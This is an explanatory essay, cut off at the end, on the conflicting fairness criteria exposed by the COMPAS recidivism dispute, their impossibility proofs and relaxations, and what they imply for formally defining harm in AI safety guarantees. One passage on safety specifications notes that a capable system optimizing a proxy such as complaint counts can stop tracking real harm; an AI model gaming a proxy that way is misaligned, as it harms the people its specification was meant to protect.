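# Conflicting fairness criteria and what they suggest about formal definitions of harm

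## What are the fairness criteria, and why would anyone want one for harm?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions and decisions treat different groups of people fairly, and how to check. Much of the work is writing definitions of "fair" that are exact enough to test on data. In 2016 and 2017, researchers proved that several of the most natural definitions cannot all hold at once under ordinary conditions. Since then, some AI safety researchers have sought mathematical proof that a system will not cause harm, which requires an exact definition of harm. Fairness is the nearest precedent for defining an everyday moral word with a formula, and the debate over how to define it took shape around a piece of software in Florida.

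The software was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe sold to courts and prisons. It used 137 questions about a defendant's record and life, none of them about race, to score the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, for which Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 Broward defendants from 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labeled 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labeled 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants low risk.

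Northpointe, now equivant, rejected the charge of bias. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that the reporters' statistics ignored how much more often Black defendants in the data reoffended. Northpointe preferred to check what share of the people labeled higher-risk went on to reoffend. That share was about the same for both races, so a judge could read the label the same way whatever the defendant's race.

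In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica denied that it had neglected the difference in reoffending. Its original analysis included a regression that adjusted for prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending, and Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. But adjusting for whether each person reoffended already adopts ProPublica's side of the dispute, because it compares people with the same outcome, while Northpointe compared people with the same risk label. Raghavan, one of the researchers who proved the conflict, argues in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (2024) that the two sides disagreed about how to measure bias and hardly at all about the data.

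### One table, two fractions

A table of predictions against outcomes is enough to show the conflict between the criteria. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, where "reoffended" means a new arrest within two years and "higher risk" means any score above 4.

| | Low-risk label | Higher-risk label |
|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 |
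| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags anyway. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not later arrested, 805 had been labeled higher-risk, a rate of 44.8 percent. (The published figure of 44.9 seems to come from rounding 44.85 a second time.) The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses, which is 532 out of 1,901 for Black defendants and 461 out of 966 for white defendants.

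Dividing the same 805 people by all 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk label gives 37 percent. For white defendants, 349 out of 854 gives 41 percent. So a higher-risk label was a false alarm slightly less often for Black defendants than for white ones. ProPublica and Northpointe had both done their arithmetic correctly, but they divided the same numbers by different totals.

The table also shows a quantity that will be important later, the *base rate*, which is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. In these data, it is 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. The score's designer has no control over these rates.

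ProPublica has been criticized for grouping scores of 5 to 7, which Northpointe labels "medium", with scores of 8 to 10, which it labels "high". It did so because Northpointe's guide for practitioners treats medium scores as worth attention too. Counting only the high scores lowers the false positive rates to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, which makes the gap smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also reports a data processing error that left too many reoffenders in the two-year sample, raising the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The error barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, but it inflates the base rates above and the share of flagged people who reoffend, the figure on which Northpointe's defense rested.

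### The criteria

Each side in the dispute had its own criterion of fairness, and some notation makes the criteria easy to compare. Let $Y=1$ when the predicted outcome is true of a person and $Y=0$ when it is not. Let $\hat{Y}=1$ when the system flags that person, let $S$ be the person's score, and let $A$ be the person's group, either $a$ or $b$. The bar in $P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$ means "among", so the expression is the probability that the outcome is true among members of group $a$, called the base rate.

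**Predictive parity** is Northpointe's criterion. Among people whom the system flags, the share who truly have the outcome is the same in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=b)$$

This criterion matters to the person who acts on the label. If "higher risk" meant a 60 percent chance of rearrest for defendants of one race and 40 percent for those of another, a judge would have a reason to discount the label for the second group but not the first, which a uniform score should prevent.

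**Calibration within groups** applies the same idea to the score instead of the yes-or-no flag. Of the people in each group who receive a score of 30 percent, about 30 percent should turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for every other score:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b) = s$$

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes this as requiring scores to mean what they are supposed to mean. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) drops the final "$= s$" and requires only that a given score, such as 7, correspond to the same reoffending rate in both groups. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly met this criterion.

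A calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Suppose a court flags everyone with a score of 60 percent or more, and the only scores in that range are 60 and 90. In one group, 80 of the 100 flagged people have a 60 and 20 have a 90. In the other, 20 have a 60 and 80 have a 90. The score is calibrated in both groups, but 66 of the flagged people in the first group reoffend and 84 in the second, because more of the second group's flagged people have a 90.

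**Equalized odds** takes ProPublica's side of the argument, though the name comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It asks for the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

With $y=0$, the equation covers people without the outcome and equalizes false positive rates. With $y=1$, it covers people with the outcome and equalizes true positive rates, and therefore false negative rates. The criterion reflects a concern for defendants. Someone who will not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a high-risk label, and should not run twice the risk of getting one because of race. Hardt and colleagues add an argument about incentives. If a lender's predictions are poor for one group, equalized odds makes the lender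 bear the cost of those errors, which gives it a reason to find better data about that group. Their weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires equal treatment only among people who merit the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply the idea to scores. *Balance for the negative class* means that people without the outcome have the same average score in every group, and *balance for the positive class* means the same for people with the outcome.

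**Demographic parity** leaves the true outcome out altogether. The system must flag or select the same share of every group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

This criterion addresses concerns about who ends up with the jobs, loans or jail cells. Chouldechova notes that it suits hiring and admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to motivate for predicting crime. It is also the easiest of the four for a bad classifier to satisfy. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (de Raaij, 2026), gives an example with two groups of four people, two qualified and two unqualified in each. A classifier that gets everyone right in one group and everyone wrong in the other passes because it selects half of each group. A perfect classifier fails when one group has a higher proportion of qualified people.

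All four criteria compare groups, but an older proposal by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues compares individuals and requires that similar people get similar treatment. For a decision rule $M$, the distance between any two people's outcomes, $D(M(x), M(y))$, must be no larger than the distance between the people, $d(x,y)$. The formula is precise, but to define $d$ someone has to decide how alike two loan applicants are, and as de Raaij points out, it isn't even clear which features should count. A formal definition of harm could likewise leave the contested part for its user to fill in.

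On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS does as follows.

| Quantity | Black defendants | White defendants | Criterion that wants them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% | Predictive parity |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | Equalized odds |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | Equalized odds |
| Share with a higher-risk label | 58.8% | 34.8% | Demographic parity |
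| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | None |

Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, no tool can make the top row and the two below it all equal across the groups.

### What a proof about harm would be a proof of

Each of these equations is a small *formal specification*, a statement of what a system must or must not do that is precise enough for a proof or a program to check. Once someone has used their judgment to choose equalized odds as the criterion, a program can calculate from the eight Broward County counts whether COMPAS meets it, without any further judgment.

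Engineers already prove that some software meets a specification. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites the CompCert compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and the seL4 microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system. It also reports that experts at the workshop it grew out of expressed substantial skepticism that the same could work for AI, given how complex some modern AI systems are. Verification also requires a written specification, and the paper notes that people often struggle to state in advance what they want from an AI system.

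*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a way to guarantee that an AI system is safe. It has three parts: a *world model*, which describes what would happen as a result of the system's actions; a *safety specification*, which describes what is acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the modeled world, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to. The guarantee depends on the world model and the specification. If the world model is wrong, the system may be dangerous even though the proof is valid. If the specification uses the word "harm" without defining it, the verifier has nothing to check and can't prove anything.

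Whether a system does harm can depend on how harm is defined. Suppose a hospital system prescribes an antibiotic that saves a patient from a fatal infection but destroys part of his hearing. The system has violated a rule against any treatment that injures a patient, but it has complied with a rule against leaving a patient worse off than he would have been untreated. A programmer could write down either rule, and a proof that the system obeys one is no evidence that it obeys the other. The hospital could still describe either proof in a press release as a proof that the system does no harm.

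*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) avoids this problem by leaving the definition of harm outside its mathematics. Its method puts a cautious upper bound on the probability that an action leads to harm, which it represents as a variable $H$ that is either 1 or 0. The paper assumes that someone has already specified what $H$ stands for, possibly in ordinary language, and treats any ambiguity in the wording as another source of uncertainty. That is a reasonable division of labor, but it means that even a bound of one in a million is only as useful as the choice of $H$.

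Some safety guarantees don't need a general theory of harm. A proof that a robot will not collide with anything, or that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens, requires only a definition of collision or a list of pathogens, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends starting with such tasks. A guarantee that a general-purpose chatbot will never give harmful advice is harder to specify, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and their circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases even when they know all the facts. An easier-to-measure proxy, such as the number of complaints, can track harm well enough in normal use but stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. More capable systems therefore need more accurate definitions of harm.

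Harm also looks harder to define than fairness in one respect. Hardt and colleagues call their criterion *oblivious*, meaning that it depends only on the joint statistics of predictions, outcomes and groups. Predictive parity and demographic parity are oblivious too, and anyone with the Broward counts can compute all three. Judging harm in the hospital example required knowing what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, which no table of outcomes contains. Such a *counterfactual* has to come from a model of causes, and it requires choosing a *baseline*, the alternative to compare with what actually happened. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several formal definitions of harm, and much of their disagreement is about which baseline to use.

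Disagreement alone would not be alarming, since rival definitions are common in young fields and one sometimes wins. De Raaij contrasts differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data that most of the field accepts, with fairness, for which researchers have proposed dozens of criteria over the past decade without settling on one. Fairness was different because of a proof that no score, however well designed, could satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe, so anyone using a score had to choose which side's criterion to violate. If definitions of harm differ only over hard cases, more careful work could still produce one that nearly everybody accepts. But they might conflict as the definitions of fairness did, with each one plausible and no system able to satisfy them all.

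## Why can the three fairness criteria not all hold at once?

Calibration, equalized odds and demographic parity conflict because each concerns fractions of the same small table of predictions and outcomes. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. When two groups have different base rates, making one fraction equal across the groups makes another differ. Kleinberg and colleagues proved this for scores and Chouldechova for yes-or-no labels, and the core of both proofs is school algebra. Such results are called *impossibility theorems* because they prove that no system can meet a whole set of conditions, even though each is plausible alone.

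### The proof for scores

Suppose a tool gives each person a probability as a score, and the scores satisfy calibration within groups. Of 100 people in a group with a score of 30 percent, 30 have the outcome, and their scores add up to 100 × 0.3 = 30. The same is true at every other score, so the group's scores add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. Dividing both totals by the size of the group shows that its average score equals its base rate, $p$.

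Now let $x$ be the average score of the people who have the outcome, and $y$ the average score of the people who do not. People with the outcome make up a share $p$ of the group, so the group's average score is $px + (1-p)y$. Calibration therefore requires

$$p = px + (1-p)y$$

which rearranges to

$$y = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-x)$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the *odds* of the outcome, the number of people who have it for each person who does not. A base rate of 50 percent gives odds of 1, and a base rate of 20 percent gives odds of 0.25. On average, people with the outcome fall short of a perfect score by $1-x$. Since calibration fixes the group's total score, that shortfall goes to people without the outcome. A group with high odds has more of this misplaced score and fewer people without the outcome to share it.

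The two balance conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in group $a$ and group $b$. Setting the two expressions for $y$ equal gives

$$\frac{p_a}{1-p_a}\,(1-x) = \frac{p_b}{1-p_b}\,(1-x)$$

If the base rates differ, the odds differ too, and the equation can hold only when $1-x$ is zero. Then $x=1$ and $y=0$. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so these averages are possible only if the tool predicted every case perfectly, giving a 1 to everyone with the outcome and a 0 to everyone without it.

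Suppose two groups have base rates of 50 and 20 percent, and a calibrated tool gives people with the outcome an average score of 0.7 in both. People without the outcome then average 0.3 in the group with the higher base rate and 0.075 in the other, a ratio of four to one. If a more accurate tool, also calibrated, raises the 0.7 to 0.9, those averages drop to 0.1 and 0.025, which is still four to one. Greater accuracy narrows the absolute gap, but the ratio equals the ratio of the two groups' odds of the outcome until the errors disappear.

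### The two exceptions, and how close a tool can get

Kleinberg and colleagues' proof shows that all three of their conditions can hold in only two cases. One is perfect prediction, which requires that people with identical records always have the same outcome. Rearrest predictions are far from perfect. COMPAS correctly labeled 65 percent of the 6,150 Broward County defendants in ProPublica's table.

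The other case where all three criteria can hold is when the groups have equal base rates. If 40 percent of each group has the outcome, a tool can give everyone a score of 40 percent. Those scores are calibrated, and the average score is the same in both groups, both for people with the outcome and for people without it. But the scores would be useless to a judge because they don't distinguish between individuals.

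When two groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three criteria, but there may be no informative score that does. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 50 percent. In one group, the records contain no information about the outcome, so the only calibrated score is 50 percent for everybody. In the other, the outcome can be predicted exactly from the records, but the only way to balance the scores between the groups is to ignore that information and give everyone 50 percent there too. It can also be hard to find out whether an informative score exists. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete if the tool must give everyone with the same record the same score. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving NP-complete problems.

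Real tools never satisfy an equation exactly, so one might hope that the conflict comes from demanding exact equality. Theorem 1.2 in the same paper addresses this. It allows each condition to be off by a proportion $\varepsilon$, so that with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the average scores of people with the outcome may differ between the groups by 1 percent. Then either the two base rates are within $f(\varepsilon)$ of each other, or people with the outcome average at least $1 - f(\varepsilon)$ in both groups, where

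$$f(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\left(1,\; 3\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{3}{4}\right)$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, $f(\varepsilon)$ does too. A tool that nearly meets all three conditions must therefore be nearly perfect, or the groups must have nearly the same base rate.

Because of the square root, $f$ shrinks slowly as the tolerance shrinks, which limits what the theorem rules out in practice. With a tolerance of 1 percent, $f$ is about 0.105, so the base rates must lie within 10.5 percentage points of each other or people with the outcome must have an average score of at least 0.895. With a tolerance of 5 percent, $f$ is about 0.32, so the theorem excludes nothing in Broward County, where the base rates are 12 points apart. The theorem shows that the impossibility does not depend on demanding exact equality, but it leaves open how close a tool could come to meeting all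 three criteria on real data.

### The proof for yes-or-no labels

The dispute over COMPAS was mostly about labels, and for labels the conflict follows from a single equation. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and predictive parity makes it equal across groups. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ have the outcome. The tool flags a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of them, so it makes $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ correct flags. For each correct flag, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false alarms. If the PPV is 0.8, for instance, there is one false alarm for every four correct flags. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false alarms, and dividing that by the $(1-p)N$ people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

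$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

This is Chouldechova's identity. It follows from the definitions of the rates and holds for any table with at least one correct flag and at least one person without the outcome. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates must be proportional to their odds of the outcome.

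In the Broward data, the base rates of 51 and 39 percent correspond to odds of 1.06 and 0.65. A tool with the same PPV and false negative rate for both races would therefore wrongly flag Black defendants at 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS wrongly flagged them at 1.91 times the rate, and the identity accounts for the difference. COMPAS flagged 72 percent of Black reoffenders but only 52 percent of white ones, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38. Its higher-risk label was slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which multiplies the ratio by 0.85. Chouldechova describes the differences in error rates as a direct consequence of using a tool with predictive parity where base rates differ. She is right that some imbalance was unavoidable, but the identity doesn't fix its size, and a tool with equal PPVs could have had a smaller gap in false positive rates than COMPAS did.

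The identity holds at every cutoff between "low" and "higher" risk, so moving the cutoff does not remove the conflict. Comparing only similar defendants does not remove it either, unless their base rates happen to be equal. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, gender, number of prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

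#### What each way out would have cost

Because the base rates are fixed, the tool's designer can choose which of the other three quantities to let differ between the groups, and Chouldechova considers each choice. If the designer keeps the PPV for Black defendants at the 59 percent that COMPAS achieved for white defendants and lowers the Black false positive rate to the white level, the Black false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, has to rise from 28 percent to about 70 percent.

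A simple rule, also from Chouldechova's paper, illustrates the effect on sentences. It gives the maximum penalty to everyone with a higher-risk label and the minimum to everyone else. The average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who don't reoffend is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If that difference is 12 months, then under COMPAS's labels Black non-reoffenders would serve on average 2.6 months more than white non-reoffenders, and Black reoffenders 2.4 months more than white reoffenders. Equalizing the false positive rates while holding the PPV at 59 percent would remove the difference among non-reoffenders, but white reoffenders would then serve about 2.4 months more than Black reoffenders.

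Chouldechova suggests that, at least in some cases, it may be better to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. If Black defendants had faced the same two error rates as white defendants, a higher-risk label would have been correct for 70 percent of the Black defendants who received it and 59 percent of the white ones, so predictive parity would not have held.

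#### Two qualifications

The exception for perfect prediction is wider for labels than for scores. Suppose a tool never raises a false alarm but misses 40 percent of the people with the outcome in each group. In both groups, its PPV is 100 percent, its false positive rate is zero, and its false negative rate is 40 percent. This imperfect tool satisfies predictive parity and equalized odds whatever the base rates are. The first version of Chouldechova's paper excludes this case by requiring the PPV to be strictly between 0 and 1. Kleinberg and colleagues' calibration condition excludes it too, because the condition also covers the people the tool does *not* flag, and a larger share of them would have the outcome in the group with the higher base rate.

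The second qualification is that the theorems apply to whatever outcome the data record, and the Broward data record new arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some of the people counted as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders of one race more often than those of another, the true difference in base rates may be larger or smaller than the recorded one. The criteria would still conflict, because the theorems require only that the recorded rates differ. But if the gap came entirely from policing, that would be a reason to fix the data before choosing between criteria.

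### An example with 1,000 people in each group

It is easier to see the effect of one change at a time in an invented example than in real data. An employer uses a screening tool to pick applicants who are likely to pass a training course. The employer receives 1,000 applications from the town of Ashton, where 500 of the applicants would pass, and 1,000 from the town of Burley, where 200 would, so the base rates are 50 percent and 20 percent.

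Suppose that in both towns the tool selects 80 percent of the applicants who would pass, and 80 percent of those it selects would pass. In Ashton, it selects 500 applicants, of whom 400 would pass and 100 would fail. In Burley, it selects 200, of whom 160 would pass and 40 would fail. The tool satisfies predictive parity and gives qualified people from each town the same chance of selection. But it selects 100 of the 500 Ashton applicants who would fail, or 20 percent, and 40 of the 800 Burley applicants who would fail, or 5 percent. The ratio of these two rates is again four to one, the same as the ratio of the two towns' odds of passing.

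The employer might try to fix this in Burley in two ways, shown below next to the results for the original tool.

| | Ashton | Burley, original tool | Burley, with Ashton's error rates | Burley, with Ashton's selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | 500 | 200 | 320 | 500 |
| Selected who would pass | 400 | 160 | 160 | 200 at most |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 50% | 40% at best |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% | 37.5% at best |
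| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% at best |
| Share of applicants selected | 50% | 20% | 32% | 50% |

To give Burley a false positive rate of 20 percent, the tool has to select 160 of the 800 applicants who would fail. It also selects 160 who would pass, so the PPV drops to 50 percent. The tool now satisfies equalized odds, but a selected applicant from Burley has a 50 percent chance of passing, compared with 80 percent for one from Ashton. To select half of the applicants from Burley, as in Ashton, the tool has to select 500 people. Only 200 applicants from Burley would pass, so the PPV can be at most 40 percent.

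Making the tool more accurate for Ashton instead would not solve the problem. If the employer cut Ashton's false positive rate to 5 percent and still selected 400 of the applicants who would pass, only 25 of those selected would fail. The two towns would then have the same error rates, but the PPV would be 94 percent in Ashton and 80 percent in Burley. Each version of the tool improves on the previous one for someone, but none has both equal error rates and equal PPVs.

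### Demographic parity against the other two

The table also shows demographic parity failing alongside equalized odds. Demographic parity applied to scores requires the two groups to have the same average score. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so the two criteria can both hold only if the base rates are equal. Even a tool that predicted rearrest perfectly in Broward County would fail demographic parity, because it would give a score of 1 to 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants.

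For equalized odds, write TPR for the true positive rate, which is $1-\text{FNR}$. The share of a group that the tool selects is made up of the people it selects correctly and the people it selects by mistake:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1) = p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$$

If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives a gap in selection rates of

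$$(p_a - p_b)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

In the example, once Burley has the same error rates as Ashton, the gap in selection rates is $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, the difference between selecting 50 percent and selecting 32 percent. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the tool selects people with the outcome at the same rate as people without it. A lottery, for example, satisfies both demographic parity and equal error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues state the conflict between demographic parity and their two balance conditions without mentioning this exception, although giving everyone the same score satisfies all of those conditions. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) includes the missing assumption, that the prediction depends at least somewhat on the true outcome. This assumption doesn't limit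 the theorem in practice, since a prediction unrelated to the outcome would be useless.

Demographic parity and predictive parity are compatible for yes-or-no labels. Correct selections, as a share of the group, equal the selection rate times the PPV, and also $p$ times the TPR. If two groups have the same selection rate and the same PPV, then $p_a \text{TPR}_a = p_b \text{TPR}_b$. As del Barrio and colleagues point out, a tool can achieve this by finding a smaller share of the qualified people in the group with the higher $p$.

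The employer could meet both criteria by selecting only 200 applicants from Ashton, 160 of whom would pass. Both towns would then have a selection rate of 20 percent and a PPV of 80 percent. But the tool would select 80 percent of the qualified applicants in Burley and only 32 percent of those in Ashton, where it would reject 340 people who would have passed. The employer could also select 500 people from each town and deliberately choose badly in Ashton, so that only 200 of the 500 selected there would pass. Both options meet the criteria, but it is hard to imagine anyone who cares about fairness recommending the second.

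The two criteria become incompatible again if the employer also requires that the people rejected from each town would have passed at the same rate. A group's base rate is the average of the pass rates for the people selected and the people rejected, weighted by the number of people in each set. If two groups have the same selection rate and the same two pass rates, they also have the same base rate. When the employer selects 200 people from each town, 42.5 percent of the people rejected from Ashton would have passed, compared with 5 percent of those rejected from Burley.

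Predictive parity is also compatible with part of equalized odds. The original screening tool had equal PPVs and equal true positive rates, so it satisfied both predictive parity and equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues' weaker criterion, which covers only the people who merit the good outcome. The whole imbalance fell on the false positive rates. That may be tolerable in hiring, where a false positive benefits the applicant. It is much harder to accept in a courtroom, where a false positive can mean jail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

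### Why a human judge faces the same limits

Neither proof refers to software. Kleinberg and colleagues define a risk assignment as any way of sorting people into sets and attaching a probability to each set, and they say explicitly that their conclusion applies equally to human decision-makers. Their model assumes that the decision-maker knows the exact probability of the outcome for every possible combination of recorded facts, which no real one does, and it allows randomization. It also covers rules whether or not they use group membership. So collecting more data, choosing a better learning method or removing questions about race from a form will not get around the theorem, unless the change makes prediction perfect.

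"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" gives an example from medicine, a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. Any imperfect test must do at least one of three things: give probabilities that are systematically too high or too low for one sex, give higher average risks to healthy people of one sex than of the other, or give higher average risks to carriers of one sex than of the other. This is true even if nobody is prejudiced, and whether the doctor relies on intuition or a blood test.

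*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) isolates the role of the base rate using an invented parole system. Of 1,000 women released on parole, 500 are arrested again, and of 1,500 men, 1,000 are. For both sexes, predictions are wrong for 40 percent of the people who are arrested again and 40 percent of those who are not, so they satisfy equalized odds. But predictions of arrest are wrong 25 percent of the time for men and 40 percent of the time for women, and predictions of no arrest are wrong 57 percent of the time for men and 40 percent of the time for women.

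Berk and colleagues then adjust the men's predictions so that a forecast of success is as reliable for men as for women. This halves the men's false negative rate to 20 percent, which breaks equalized odds. Forecasts of failure are still less reliable for women, wrong for 40 percent of the women who receive them and 20 percent of the men. A parole board that relied only on interviews and experience would produce the same tables if it made the same number of mistakes.

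Returning to human judgment would leave the conflict in place and make it harder to measure which criterion the decisions violate, and by how much. ProPublica could check COMPAS because the software left a score for every defendant. A judge who jails a defendant usually records no probability, and nobody sees what that defendant would have done if released. The false positive rate of judges who detain people therefore depends on a counterfactual, and estimating it requires assumptions that the Broward County table did not need.

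## Does loosening the criteria, or adding more of them, remove the conflict?

The impossibility proofs assume that each fairness measure must be exactly equal across groups, that a single output must meet every criterion, and that the tool must decide every case. Researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions and found tools that nearly satisfy both ProPublica's and Northpointe's criteria. But the groups' base rates still differ, and that difference appears in some quantity that the relaxed criteria leave out.

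### Allowing a margin

Few people would call a tool unfair because its false positive rate was 20 percent for one group and 21 percent for another. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) therefore tested the effect of allowing a small margin between groups. They used a computer to list the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV, in whole percentage points, that two groups could have without violating Chouldechova's identity. Across all pairs of base rates, the number of combinations rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a margin of 10 points. With a 5-point margin, there were many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

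A combination that is mathematically possible may be impossible in real data, so Bell and colleagues tested five datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils' grades, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and the American Community Survey. These gave 32 pairings of an outcome with an attribute such as sex or race. For each pairing, they used a solver to search for a set of people to flag, about 70 percent of whom had the outcome. Each group's two error rates and PPV had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. In 29 of the 32 pairings, they found a suitable set of at least one size. The table shows the three failures and the three successes with the largest gaps in base rates. The odds ratios are calculated from the published base rates.

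| Outcome and groups | Lowest and highest base rate | Ratio of odds | Share of people flagged, where a solution existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, by sex | 44.8%, 90.1% | 11.2 | 5–10% |
| Travel time to work, by race | 48.5%, 69.2% | 2.4 | 5–55% |
| Income, by race | 25.3%, 44.9% | 2.4 | 5–50% |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4.3%, 10.7% | 2.7 | None |
| Loan default, by education | 10.5%, 25.4% | 2.9 | None |
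| German exam, rural or urban | 8.6%, 27.0% | 3.9 | None |

The gap in percentage points predicts difficulty poorly. The solver failed on the Ukrainian exam, where the gap was 6 points, but succeeded on travel time, where it was 21 points. The ratio of the odds, which appears in Chouldechova's identity, predicts the failures better.

Diabetes is the exception, and it shows a weakness in the test. A tool that flags few people misses nearly everyone with the outcome in both groups, so the false negative rates look similar even if it treats the groups very differently. With these base rates, a screening rule could find 3 percent of the women with diabetes and 16 percent of the men. Its false negative rates would be 97 and 84 percent, its PPVs 76 and 64 percent, and its false positive rates 8.6 and 7.3 percent. All three pairs are within the permitted range, yet the rule would be more than five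 times as likely to find a man with the disease as a woman with it.

The solver also used information about who had the outcome to choose whom to flag, and no real tool has that information. Bell and colleagues proved that suitable sets of people to flag exist, but they leave open how to find a model that can pick one from people's records alone.

In Broward County, allowing the rates for Black and white defendants to differ by up to 5 points would let a tool meet all three criteria. Such a tool could keep COMPAS's labels for white defendants while flagging 47.5 percent of Black defendants who reoffend and 28.3 percent of those who don't, with a PPV of 64 percent for Black defendants. All three figures are within 5 points of those for white defendants. But this tool would miss many more Black reoffenders than COMPAS, which flagged 72 percent of them. Among defendants labeled low-risk, 44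 percent of Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 29 percent of white defendants. The mismatch would now be in this rate, which none of the three criteria measures.

#### How this fits with Theorem 1.2

Kleinberg and colleagues' Theorem 1.2 requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but it hardly conflicts with Bell and colleagues' results because it defines "nearly" so loosely. At the 20 percent tolerance used in Bell and colleagues' experiments, the deviation it allows, $f(\varepsilon)$, is about 0.94, so the theorem excludes almost nothing. Its fairness conditions are also stricter, because calibration, unlike predictive parity, covers people who are not flagged.

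Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a sharper version for calibrated scores. Let $x_a$ and $y_a$ be the average scores in group $a$ of people with and without the outcome, and let $d_1$ and $d_0$ be the differences between the two groups in those averages. Then

$$(p_a-p_b)\,(1-x_a+y_a) = p_b\,d_1 + (1-p_b)\,d_0$$

The right side is a weighted average of the two gaps that the balance conditions require to be zero. The left side is the difference in base rates multiplied by the amount of misplaced score. If a calibrated score gave Black reoffenders in Broward County an average of 0.6, Black defendants who did not reoffend would average 0.42. The weighted average of the gaps would then be about 10 points, so a 5-point margin would not be enough for that score. Loosening the criteria helps most when the base rates are close or the predictions are good.

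### Calibrating the score and equalizing the decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues apply all their conditions to the score, and Chouldechova applies hers to the label. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the score to be calibrated but require equal error rates only for the decision someone makes by applying a cutoff to the score.

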